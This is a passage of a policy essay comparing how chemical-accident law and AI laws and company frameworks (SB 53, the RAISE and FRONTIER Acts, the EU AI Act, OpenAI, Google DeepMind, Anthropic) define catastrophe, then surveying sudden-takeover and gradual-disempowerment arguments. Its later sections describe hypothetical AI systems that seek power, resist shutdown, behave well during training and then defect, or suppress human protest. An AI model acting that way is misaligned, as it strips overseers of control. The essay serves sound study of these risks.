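Some evidence supports the Commission's reading, though it falls well short of proving that the law has succeeded. Between 2019 and 2022, nine governments prohibited the use of 67 unsafe sites. Some of those sites might otherwise have had an accident, though nobody can know how many. The Commission also reports that the EU had fewer than 30 major accidents a year on average from 2005 to 2022, and fewer in the latest period. But the Commission has no comparison group of similar plants without the directive, and better technology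 or late reporting could explain part of the fall.

The laws specific to slow harms also failed, so they need the same scrutiny. From 1990 to 2009, while Miteni's consultants were finding contamination, Italy had no formal limits for those pollutants in soil and groundwater. From 1997 it required contaminated land to be reported, but relied on the polluter to come forward. In June 2017, four years after the discovery, ARPAV (2017) was still waiting for the environment ministry to set formal limits for all twelve PFAS it monitored.

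A shortage of visits does not seem to be the main explanation either, at least in recent years. SNPA (2023), the network of Italy's environment agencies, reports that in 2021 Italian inspectors visited about 28% of the installations that hold an environmental permit for their routine emissions, 29% of upper-tier Seveso sites and 14% of lower-tier ones. An inspector who checks emissions against a list of limits will pass a substance that is not on the list, even if visits are frequent.

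The ten deaths therefore occurred despite a fairly strict accident law, while the 11,000 occurred under exposure laws that came late or had large gaps. The figures don't measure how dangerous the two kinds of harm would be without any law, which is closer to the situation of a new technology such as AI, so the ratio for chemicals should not be applied to software.

Miteni supports the narrower conclusion that a company can be under the strictest tier of accident supervision for years while doing serious slow harm from the same site. An AI developer that passed every test for catastrophic accidents could also be doing serious slow harm. But site inspectors could have caught Miteni's harm if their remit had included the groundwater and they had seen the consultants' reports. Most EU governments now provide for joint or coordinated inspections under the Seveso and industrial-emissions rules,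 which makes such a gap easier to close. Asbestos harm, by contrast, came from many scattered sources, so there was no single site to inspect.

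## How AI laws and company rules define catastrophe

American AI laws define catastrophe more narrowly than the Seveso Directive defines a major accident. They count deaths and losses only from a single incident, and only if it is one of a few listed kinds. The EU's AI rules are much broader. AI companies' own rules differ most clearly over whether to include the manipulation of users.

### California's single incident

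Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and send the state their assessments of it, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. Most of the law's duties therefore depend on what that phrase means. The definition, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out, has five parts:

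- The risk must be foreseeable and material.
- The developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, must contribute materially to the harm.
- The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.
- It must arise from "a single incident".
- In that incident the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

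Parts of the definition are fairly broad. Because it is based on risk, a developer has duties before anyone gets hurt, as the operator of a Seveso site does. The model only has to contribute to the harm, so the law could still apply if the main culprit were a terrorist who used the model to make a nerve agent.

The definition does not contain the word "sudden", and it does not limit how long an incident may last or how long the harm may take to appear. If someone released an AI-designed virus at an airport and people died of it over the following year, all their deaths would count. The definition excludes harm that adds up over many separate incidents, however brief each one is.

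SB 53 does not define "incident", which could matter a great deal for software that runs in many copies. An AI agent might, for example, trick 600,000 people into paying $2,000 each, for a total loss of $1.2 billion. Theft by false pretence is on the law's list. If one copy did this over six weeks, a court might well see one incident. If 600 copies each defrauded 1,000 people, the court would have to decide whether 600 thefts of $2 million each count as one incident because the copies share a flaw. The Florida judges in the engine-oil case faced a similar question about repeated spills.

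The definition's grammar is also slightly ambiguous. There is no comma between "property" and "arising from a single incident", so a lawyer could argue that only property damage has to come from one incident. A court would probably reject that reading, because the list of weapons, crimes and loss of control depends on the same words and so would not apply to deaths either. The main federal bill has nearly the same definition but puts a comma after "property", which largely removes the ambiguity.

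The list leaves out some ordinary accidents. Suppose hundreds of hospitals use the same model to check prescriptions, and after a faulty update it approves tenfold doses for one afternoon, killing two hundred patients. The event is sudden, has one source and would be easy to trace. But it falls outside the list because the model did not help anyone make a weapon, did not evade anyone's control and, if doctors signed the prescriptions, did not act without human oversight. Seveso III, by contrast, puts the words "such as" before its examples of major accidents, so an unlisted type can still qualify.

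Earlier proposals defined catastrophe more broadly. SB 1047, a previous bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, also covered other grave harm to public safety and security, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 53 then became narrower in the legislature, partly to meet opponents' concerns, and a late change excluded any loss in the value of shares. If AI trading systems reacted to one another and erased $500 billion in share value, none of that loss would count as property damage. The law therefore leaves out one of the clearest examples of systemic harm, even when it happens within minutes.

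### New York and Congress follow California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version addressed "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or serious criminal conduct by an AI model, but it did not have to come from a single incident.

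Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition almost word for word. Hochul signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York lowered the casualty threshold but added a requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The older text covered cumulative harm better, at least on paper.

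The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the numerical thresholds in California's law and its requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the bill with four colleagues. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee since 23 July, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill is closer to Seveso than California's law is in one respect. It would treat loss of control, or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody got hurt, while California's law requires a death or an injury in both cases.

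The FRONTIER Act also has a test for acceptable risk, which counts diffuse benefits but not diffuse harms. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not limit which benefits count, so an evaluator could include ten minutes saved each day by a billion people. But the evaluator counts only harm that could reach the threshold in a single incident, so a model that did a little good and slightly more harm to each of its users could pass easily.

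The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is "present or impending". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and no other federal body could restrict a model on these grounds.

Imminence is also central to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological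 weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Anthropic has since promised to revise part of the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, but the wording it called imprecise concerns state laws, not imminence.

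There is good reason to require imminence before an official can switch off a product that millions of people use, because an administration could otherwise use the power against a company it disliked. But the test is hard to apply to cumulative harm. An engineer can tell when a tank is about to burst, but nobody could have named the day on which harm from asbestos became imminent. Both American bills are also narrower on this point than the industrial law they resemble, since Seveso III bans the use of seriously deficient sites even when no accident is close.

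According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators have discussed a different approach, in which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they are meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty could cover slow harm, depending on how legislators defined harm. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

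### The EU treats speed as optional

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, able to spread at scale and significant for the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The term covers harm to a shared system such as a market, but it would also cover a chemical attack. The Act sets no casualty threshold.

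Recital 110, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, lists "major accidents", disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health as examples of systemic risk. It also lists harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. The EU's legislators therefore considered sudden accidents and deliberately included other kinds of harm as well.

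The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, is the clearest of these documents on speed. It lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, which largely repeat the Act, and six contributing ones. A slow risk can still qualify because "high velocity" is only a contributing characteristic. Another is that the risk grows with the number of users. American lawmakers define covered models by the computing power used to train them, and reserve the heavier duties for developers with large revenues or budgets. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model as posing systemic risk partly because of how many people use it.

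Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. In the code, harmful manipulation roughly means using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. It can be a single operation or a gradual process with no identifiable accident. None of the American definitions includes harmful manipulation.

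For other risks, the company considers a long list, from public mental health to the concentration of power, and decides which to include. A developer has little commercial reason to add a fifth risk that its rivals ignore. The essential characteristics may also exclude some diffuse harm. A chatbot that flattered lonely people until they stopped seeing their friends could affect millions, but because even a fairly weak model can flatter, the harm is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities, and the code might not apply. Even so, CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and types of harm than any current American state law.

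### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google adds manipulation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 determines which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and when it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI tracks a type of harm only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These thresholds are far higher than California's, and the framework does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

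OpenAI's test is "instantaneous or irremediable", so a slow harm could qualify if nobody could feasibly stop or repair it. In practice, the test would be hard to meet early enough. The company could still withdraw or retrain the model in any given month, so a slow harm would look remediable, perhaps until people and institutions depended on the model too much for anyone to withdraw it.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories and graded models on each from low to critical. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three. The 2025 version dropped the category, and OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sets no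 tiers for harmful manipulation, so no particular level of persuasive ability triggers extra safeguards under it.

The decision follows fairly naturally from the criteria. A model that slowly shifts political opinion does no instantaneous harm, and people can change their minds back. But persuasion might also damage people's ability to correct the harm. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who warns that persuasive AI could weaken people's ability to cooperate, and even to discuss the dangers of AI. SB 53 itself does not cover persuasion.

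Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a "critical capability level" for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The change can happen over the course of people's interactions with a model, so it need not be sudden. But the expected harm must be severe in scale, and the setting must be one Google has identified. A slight shift in what a billion people believe about everyday matters would probably not reach this level.

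Anthropic's approach is closer to OpenAI's. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, described catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Direct causation is hard to show for any harm with many contributing causes. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for governments, recommends a definition in line with SB 53. It names four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. It does not list manipulation. Automated research could build up over months or years, but Anthropic includes it mainly because it could accelerate the other three risks.

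### A thousand deaths and no incident

The earlier example of a model that causes 1,000 deaths a year among a billion users shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the deaths come from slightly wrong medical advice, worse sleep, and despair that deepens in a few users after long conversations. On average, fewer than three people die each day, in different countries and from different causes, and no single incident causes 50 deaths. If California's law added deaths across incidents, the total would pass 50 on the nineteenth day of the year.

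| Rule | Would these deaths count as a catastrophe? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act | No | No single incident, and no listed kind of conduct |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | No biological weapon, cyberattack or escape from control |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Possibly, as a risk to public health | The developer would have to identify it, since it is not one of the four specified risks |
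| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Probably not | The deaths are not simultaneous, and the company could still change the model |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Probably not | Most of the deaths do not come from manipulation |

Removing the words "single incident" would not be enough, because someone would still have to detect the deaths. About eight in every thousand people worldwide die each year, so among a billion users of average age and health, about 8 million would die each year anyway. Chance alone would change that total by about √8,000,000, or 2,800, in a typical year. An extra 1,000 deaths would be undetectable against that variation, even with a perfect comparison group.

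If all 1,000 deaths were suicides, they would be easier to detect than if they were spread across all causes of death, much as mesothelioma is easier to attribute than ordinary lung disease. A billion people have very roughly 90,000 suicides a year, and chance would move that number by only about 300, so an extra 1,000 would in principle stand out. But suicide rates vary by more than one per cent for many other reasons, and there is no similar group of a billion non-users for comparison. The statistics therefore wouldn't prove that the model caused the deaths.

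The model might also save lives. If its medical advice prevented 5,000 deaths a year while causing 1,000, a law that banned it after the fifty-first death would do more harm than good. An explosion has no such benefits, which is one reason casualty counts work better for accidents than for cumulative harms.

### The case for narrow definitions

The example is a decent defence of the drafters' approach. Hochul complained about specificity because companies need to know what their duties are. A developer can test whether a model helps people make a nerve agent, and write down in advance what it will do if the model does. It is much harder to say which test result would show that a model was making public debate worse. OpenAI's measurability requirement reflects the same concern. A broad duty that nobody can measure may create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

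Severity is another reason. Anthropic says the harms on its list are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects the list to change. The California committee notes that bias, privacy violations and worker displacement have already happened, while the evidence on loss of control is less established. Legislators may still reasonably give priority to loss of control if it could kill millions, since they could not wait for it to happen before acting.

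Drafters of AI laws also rely on other laws to cover other harms, as the Seveso legislators did. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but it would leave them free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children. ZwillGen (2025) notes that some states are working on rules for companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. This division is sensible if the other laws exist and are enforced. At Trissino, the accident law applied for years while there were no limits on slow pollution. AI laws for particular uses could leave a similar gap, because a model might do a little harm through each of many uses, none of which seems worth regulating.

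Critics can fairly object that narrow definitions are less clear than their supporters suggest, because courts will have to decide what "incident" means and how much a model must do to "materially contribute". Critics can also object that some harms are hard to measure partly because nobody is required to measure them. Developers hold conversation records and can compare groups of users who receive different versions of a model, so a law could require such comparisons without setting a casualty threshold.

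Most public criticism of Anthropic's draft, however, addressed other issues. Hashim and the advocates he quotes wanted stronger powers to stop a dangerous model, stricter rules for evaluators and room for the rules to evolve. They mostly accepted that the relevant dangers were weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The many laws that share one definition of catastrophe were not developed independently, so their agreement is not proof of a settled expert judgement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a June 2026 draft of the federal bill largely matched the state laws on catastrophic risk. CSIS describes how the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped to shape most of these texts. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill's requirements would formalise what many frontier companies already did. The shared definition is therefore better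 evidence of what legislators could pass and companies would accept than of how an AI catastrophe would happen.

The procedures for updating these laws also mostly concern who is covered. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Either legislature would have to pass a new law to count harms that no single incident produces.

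## Theoretical arguments for sudden and for gradual catastrophe

American legislators defined AI catastrophe as a single incident without any such catastrophe to learn from, so the cases for and against that choice both rest on theoretical arguments. The arguments for a sudden catastrophe are convincing if AI systems could become powerful faster than people can respond, and those for a gradual one are convincing if people could respond but would have good reasons at each step not to. Nobody has shown which of these conditions will hold, and some of the best-known accounts of gradual catastrophe end in a sudden event.

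Most of these arguments concern *existential* catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also includes permanent dictatorship and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. This threshold is far higher than the 50 deaths in California's law, so a scenario can fall short of it and still be well worth preventing.

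### Takeover and mass-casualty misuse

Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes events that are bad only in combination. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) regards this as the conventional view of AI risk and calls it the decisive hypothesis. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanently cripples civilisation. We can use Ord's definition to classify a loss of control that takes fifty years, but not to predict whether one will happen.

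The main argument for a decisive catastrophe concerns takeover by an AI system far more intelligent than people. It goes roughly like this:

1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.
2. For almost any goal, it helps to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.
3. Developers will build a system whose goals conflict with human interests, and will not realise in time.
4. That system will become too powerful to stop before people can respond.
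5. Therefore, AI could take control abruptly and permanently.

The first two premises come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose best-known example is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible. The system might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or to use their bodies as raw material. These premises explain why a system might seek power, but only the fourth explains why the catastrophe would be sudden.

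Kasirzadeh describes the usual reasoning for the fourth premise as a loop in which the system acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing limits its growth the way scarce prey limits a population of predators. The argument for a sudden takeover depends heavily on how fast this growth is, which its premises do not specify. A system that controlled a thousandth of the world's computing power would need about ten doublings to control all of it. That would take a decade if its share doubled every year, but only ten weeks if it doubled every week, which might leave governments very little time to respond.

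The argument from misuse is that AI could help people make weapons capable of killing millions, such as an engineered virus. Many groups that might want such a weapon lack the expertise to make it, and AI models could supply that expertise. If enough people have access to such models, somebody will eventually succeed. The argument assumes neither superintelligence nor an AI with hostile goals. Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that an accidental leak becomes more likely as more groups hold such weapons, since even highly secure laboratories have had leaks.

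The third step is the most open to dispute, because a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In February 2025 Bales thought that language models probably did not yet raise the risk substantially, but that they could come to do so. Models have become far more capable since then. Defences could improve too, but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Misuse is the better argument for single-incident laws, because the release of a virus has a date and a culprit, and an investigator might trace the help the culprit received back to a particular model. It is a weaker argument about existential catastrophe, because civilisation would very probably survive a pandemic that killed one per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people. Legislators need not care much about that distinction, since preventing 80 million deaths is reason enough for a law.

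### Christiano's whimper and bang

Much of the argument for a gradual catastrophe appears in *What failure looks like*, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted online in March 2019. Christiano wrote that none of its concerns were new. The post has two parts, and people who cite it as a gradual scenario sometimes forget the second.

In the first part, society goes out "with a whimper". Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as less reported crime, and badly for what they actually want, such as less crime. AI widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies. Police departments cut complaints by suppressing them, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and investors own more on paper while controlling less. For a while people notice these problems and correct the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them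 to correct without AI, and the AI that helps them is also pursuing something measurable. There may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

In the second part, catastrophe comes "with a bang". Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence, because seeking influence gives a system good reason to perform well in training. Such systems would behave well for as long as that served their aims. Then, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few of them would fail or defect. That would push others into conditions they were not trained for, and the failures would cascade until people could not recover. Christiano also worries that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning. The long, unnoticed build-up resembles what accident researchers call incubation.

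In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the gradual phase is unstable and would not last long. He argued that if people still have fairly trustworthy AI, they will use it to build better AI and undo the damage, but if they have lost the power to do so, things will quickly get much worse, up to a near-total loss of control. Shulman also complained that the post hid the outcome, in which AI systems control the armies.

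Christiano partly agreed. He thought an AI takeover by force might follow the gradual phase after about a year, and that the gradual phase might seem quite brief to an onlooker. He focused on that phase anyway because it contains people's last chances to act. That seems to me the right focus for law, because a regime has to take effect while people can still change course, even if the visible disaster comes later and happens fast.

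One side of Shulman's dilemma is weak, because people who are able to undo the damage may not want to, or may not agree that there is any. A company whose AI keeps customers hooked could already use the same AI to make its product healthier, but it would earn less. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how people then lose the option of undoing the damage. Once AI systems do most of the world's work, little of it is done by anyone who wants the change reversed, and the systems could stop people who tried. Still, Christiano's median expectation in 2019 was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

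### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Kasirzadeh offers the accumulative hypothesis as an alternative to the decisive one. An accumulative catastrophe builds up as follows:

1. AI causes many limited harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses.
2. These harms spread through connected economic, political and military systems, and make one another worse.
3. Each disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next.
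4. Eventually a moderate shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, labelled MISTER for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

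The weakening takes about fifteen years, but the attack is sudden. If an AI model carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight and more than 50 people died, it would probably count as a catastrophe under California's law. A developer could then have a duty to prevent the attack, but the law would not require anyone to repair the weakness that made it fatal.

The scenario is less persuasive as evidence that accumulation matters, because its trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better test would use a shock that societies have survived before, such as a banking crisis, and explain why they would not survive it in 2040.

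Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. Most economies recovered after COVID-19, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and supplies.

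A more modest version of the hypothesis avoids this difficulty. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) concerns the risk that develops through repeated conversations between a person and a chatbot. Each reply may be sympathetic and break no rule, yet together the replies may lead the person toward harm. Because this version does not require civilisation to collapse, it is easier to believe and test, but it gives less support to the claim that slow harm could be existential.

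### Gradual disempowerment without a final shock

In the perfect storm, lasting ruin still arrives with a crash. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control permanently without one. Their argument has six claims, which come down to this:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people to work, spend, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
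2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition will push firms and governments to use it, and those that refuse will lose ground.
4. As the dependence shrinks, so does people's ability to steer these systems, whether by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.
5. Failure in one system will weaken the others.
6. Therefore, people could become unable to influence their future, even though no AI system ever seized power.

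Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Farmers grow coffee because people who earn wages can buy it. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, their ability to buy things. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but most economic activity no longer has anything to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

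The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas used to spread only through people, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. AI systems can now create ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because models reproduce it easily, though it did little harm.

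States depend on people for taxes and for service as soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and equipped with automated security forces would not need people for either purpose. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

The comparison supports the first premise but is not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently outlast the dependence that helped to create them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army. No country has ever been able to do without its people altogether, so the argument's most important premise has not really been tested.

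Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not check one another, because influence can travel in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, it replaces their lost incomes but gains economic power over them.

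Permanent disempowerment is harder to establish than a loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two conditions for it: people must lose meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Women in most countries could not vote in 1900, and most can now, so a group can lack formal power for centuries and still gain it. An argument that people will lose influence therefore meets only the first condition.

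*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to explain how gradual disempowerment could become irreversible. In its account, AI systems that allocate resources to whatever attracts attention make human deliberation look inefficient. It then becomes rational to delegate more decisions to AI, and people lose the skill of making them. Without that skill they cannot contest decisions, which makes the loss irreversible. If each of the five links in this chain had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). At 90% each, it would have a 59% chance. The same arithmetic applies to the takeover argument, which is also a chain.

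Researchers have begun to measure a milder kind of disempowerment in individual chatbot conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and structural than this.

Gradual disempowerment would give a major-hazard regime almost nothing to regulate. It involves no accident to report and no single site to inspect, and each firm that replaces a manager with software makes a lawful and perhaps sensible decision.

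### Harms that multiply

Bales's polycrisis model combines sudden and slow harms. It has three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will interact so that together they do much more damage than they would separately, and the total will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. For two harms A and B, the second claim is:

harm(A and B together) > harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

Suppose that a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 1,000 people in a normal month, and that a disease outbreak would kill 10,000 if the hospitals were working. If the attack comes during the outbreak, 20,000 people might die. That is 9,000 more than the two events would kill separately, and it would be hard to determine under an accident law who should have prevented those additional deaths.

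The first claim is the easiest to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents and falling wages, and the financial cost of some of these harms is already known. The WannaCry cyberattack, which did not need AI, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The second claim is plausible for particular pairs of harms but uncertain in general, because harms can also offset one another. For example, a frightening cyberattack might persuade governments to keep AI out of power stations, which would make later accidents less likely.

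Bales aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies ways a mission might fail, and does not try to show that it is probable. Bales also deliberately sets aside most of AI's benefits and assumes without argument that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for people to engage with it, and that AI agents will not have insatiable goals. Those assumptions more or less deny the premises that make a takeover sudden, so someone who believes in rapid takeover will reject the polycrisis model at the start.

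### Would people resist?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička made the most direct criticism of the gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. use only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm leads to more harm, and leave out the opposing kind, in which harm provokes people to stop it. In their scenarios, societies slide towards ruin "without meaningful opposition", which is not how societies have usually behaved.

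English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks they may be better able to organise. A uniform worldwide decline also seems unlikely, because countries would react differently. The EU's labour protections might soften job losses, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use AI. Jedlička also expects that fear of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval before anyone builds it, and calls this a "social singularity".

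The charge of using only reinforcing feedback is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and a footnote discusses the point at which opposing feedback can no longer contain the damage. Christiano expected populist movements for reform, and thought that some states might "really put on the brakes" but would then fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues also mention protest, but argue that AI-equipped security forces could predict and suppress it. These texts were all written before Jedlička's paper, so they address the general objection but not its details.

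They do contain a good answer to the historical examples. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and an uprising may succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. If AI replaces both the workers and the soldiers, people could be as angry as the Luddites but have much less leverage. The Luddites also lost, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

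But people can resist before they become powerless, as the screenwriters did when they went on strike while studios still needed them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether enough people will object while their objections can still have an effect. Visible harms such as layoffs will probably provoke resistance early. A slow decline in people's ability to judge what they read may not, because they would need that same ability to notice the decline.

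*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a growth model in which people resist the danger by spending on safety. They spend more as they become richer and see the danger growing, so the risk rises at first and later falls. This result fails if countries cannot coordinate, and it assumes that people recognise the danger in time.

Jedlička allows that resistance may fail to save us. Societies have usually corrected themselves so far, but only a society that survived can observe this, and a more intelligent AI might disrupt that correction in new ways. Jedlička also accepts that a takeover could happen whatever the public does, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

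Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to doubt both sudden takeover and rapid disempowerment. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change, which they think will be slower than the technology. A new drug still needs clinical trials, however fast AI discovers it. They think many AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. The paper develops a position from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

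Slow institutions would give people time to repair damage. They would not necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues argue could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Slow change may also attract less resistance. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform and do not rely on delay alone. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

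### A model of damage and recovery

A very simple model makes the dispute clearer. None of the authors above uses it, and its numbers are arbitrary. Let D be the damage that a society is carrying, in lost trust, weakened institutions and so on. AI adds an amount *a* each year, and society heals a fraction *r* of the existing damage each year:

dD/dt = a − rD

Damage, D, grows until healing keeps up with it, at D = a/r. Society collapses if D goes above a limit K. A sudden shock adds to D, so it causes collapse if it is larger than the remaining margin, K − D.

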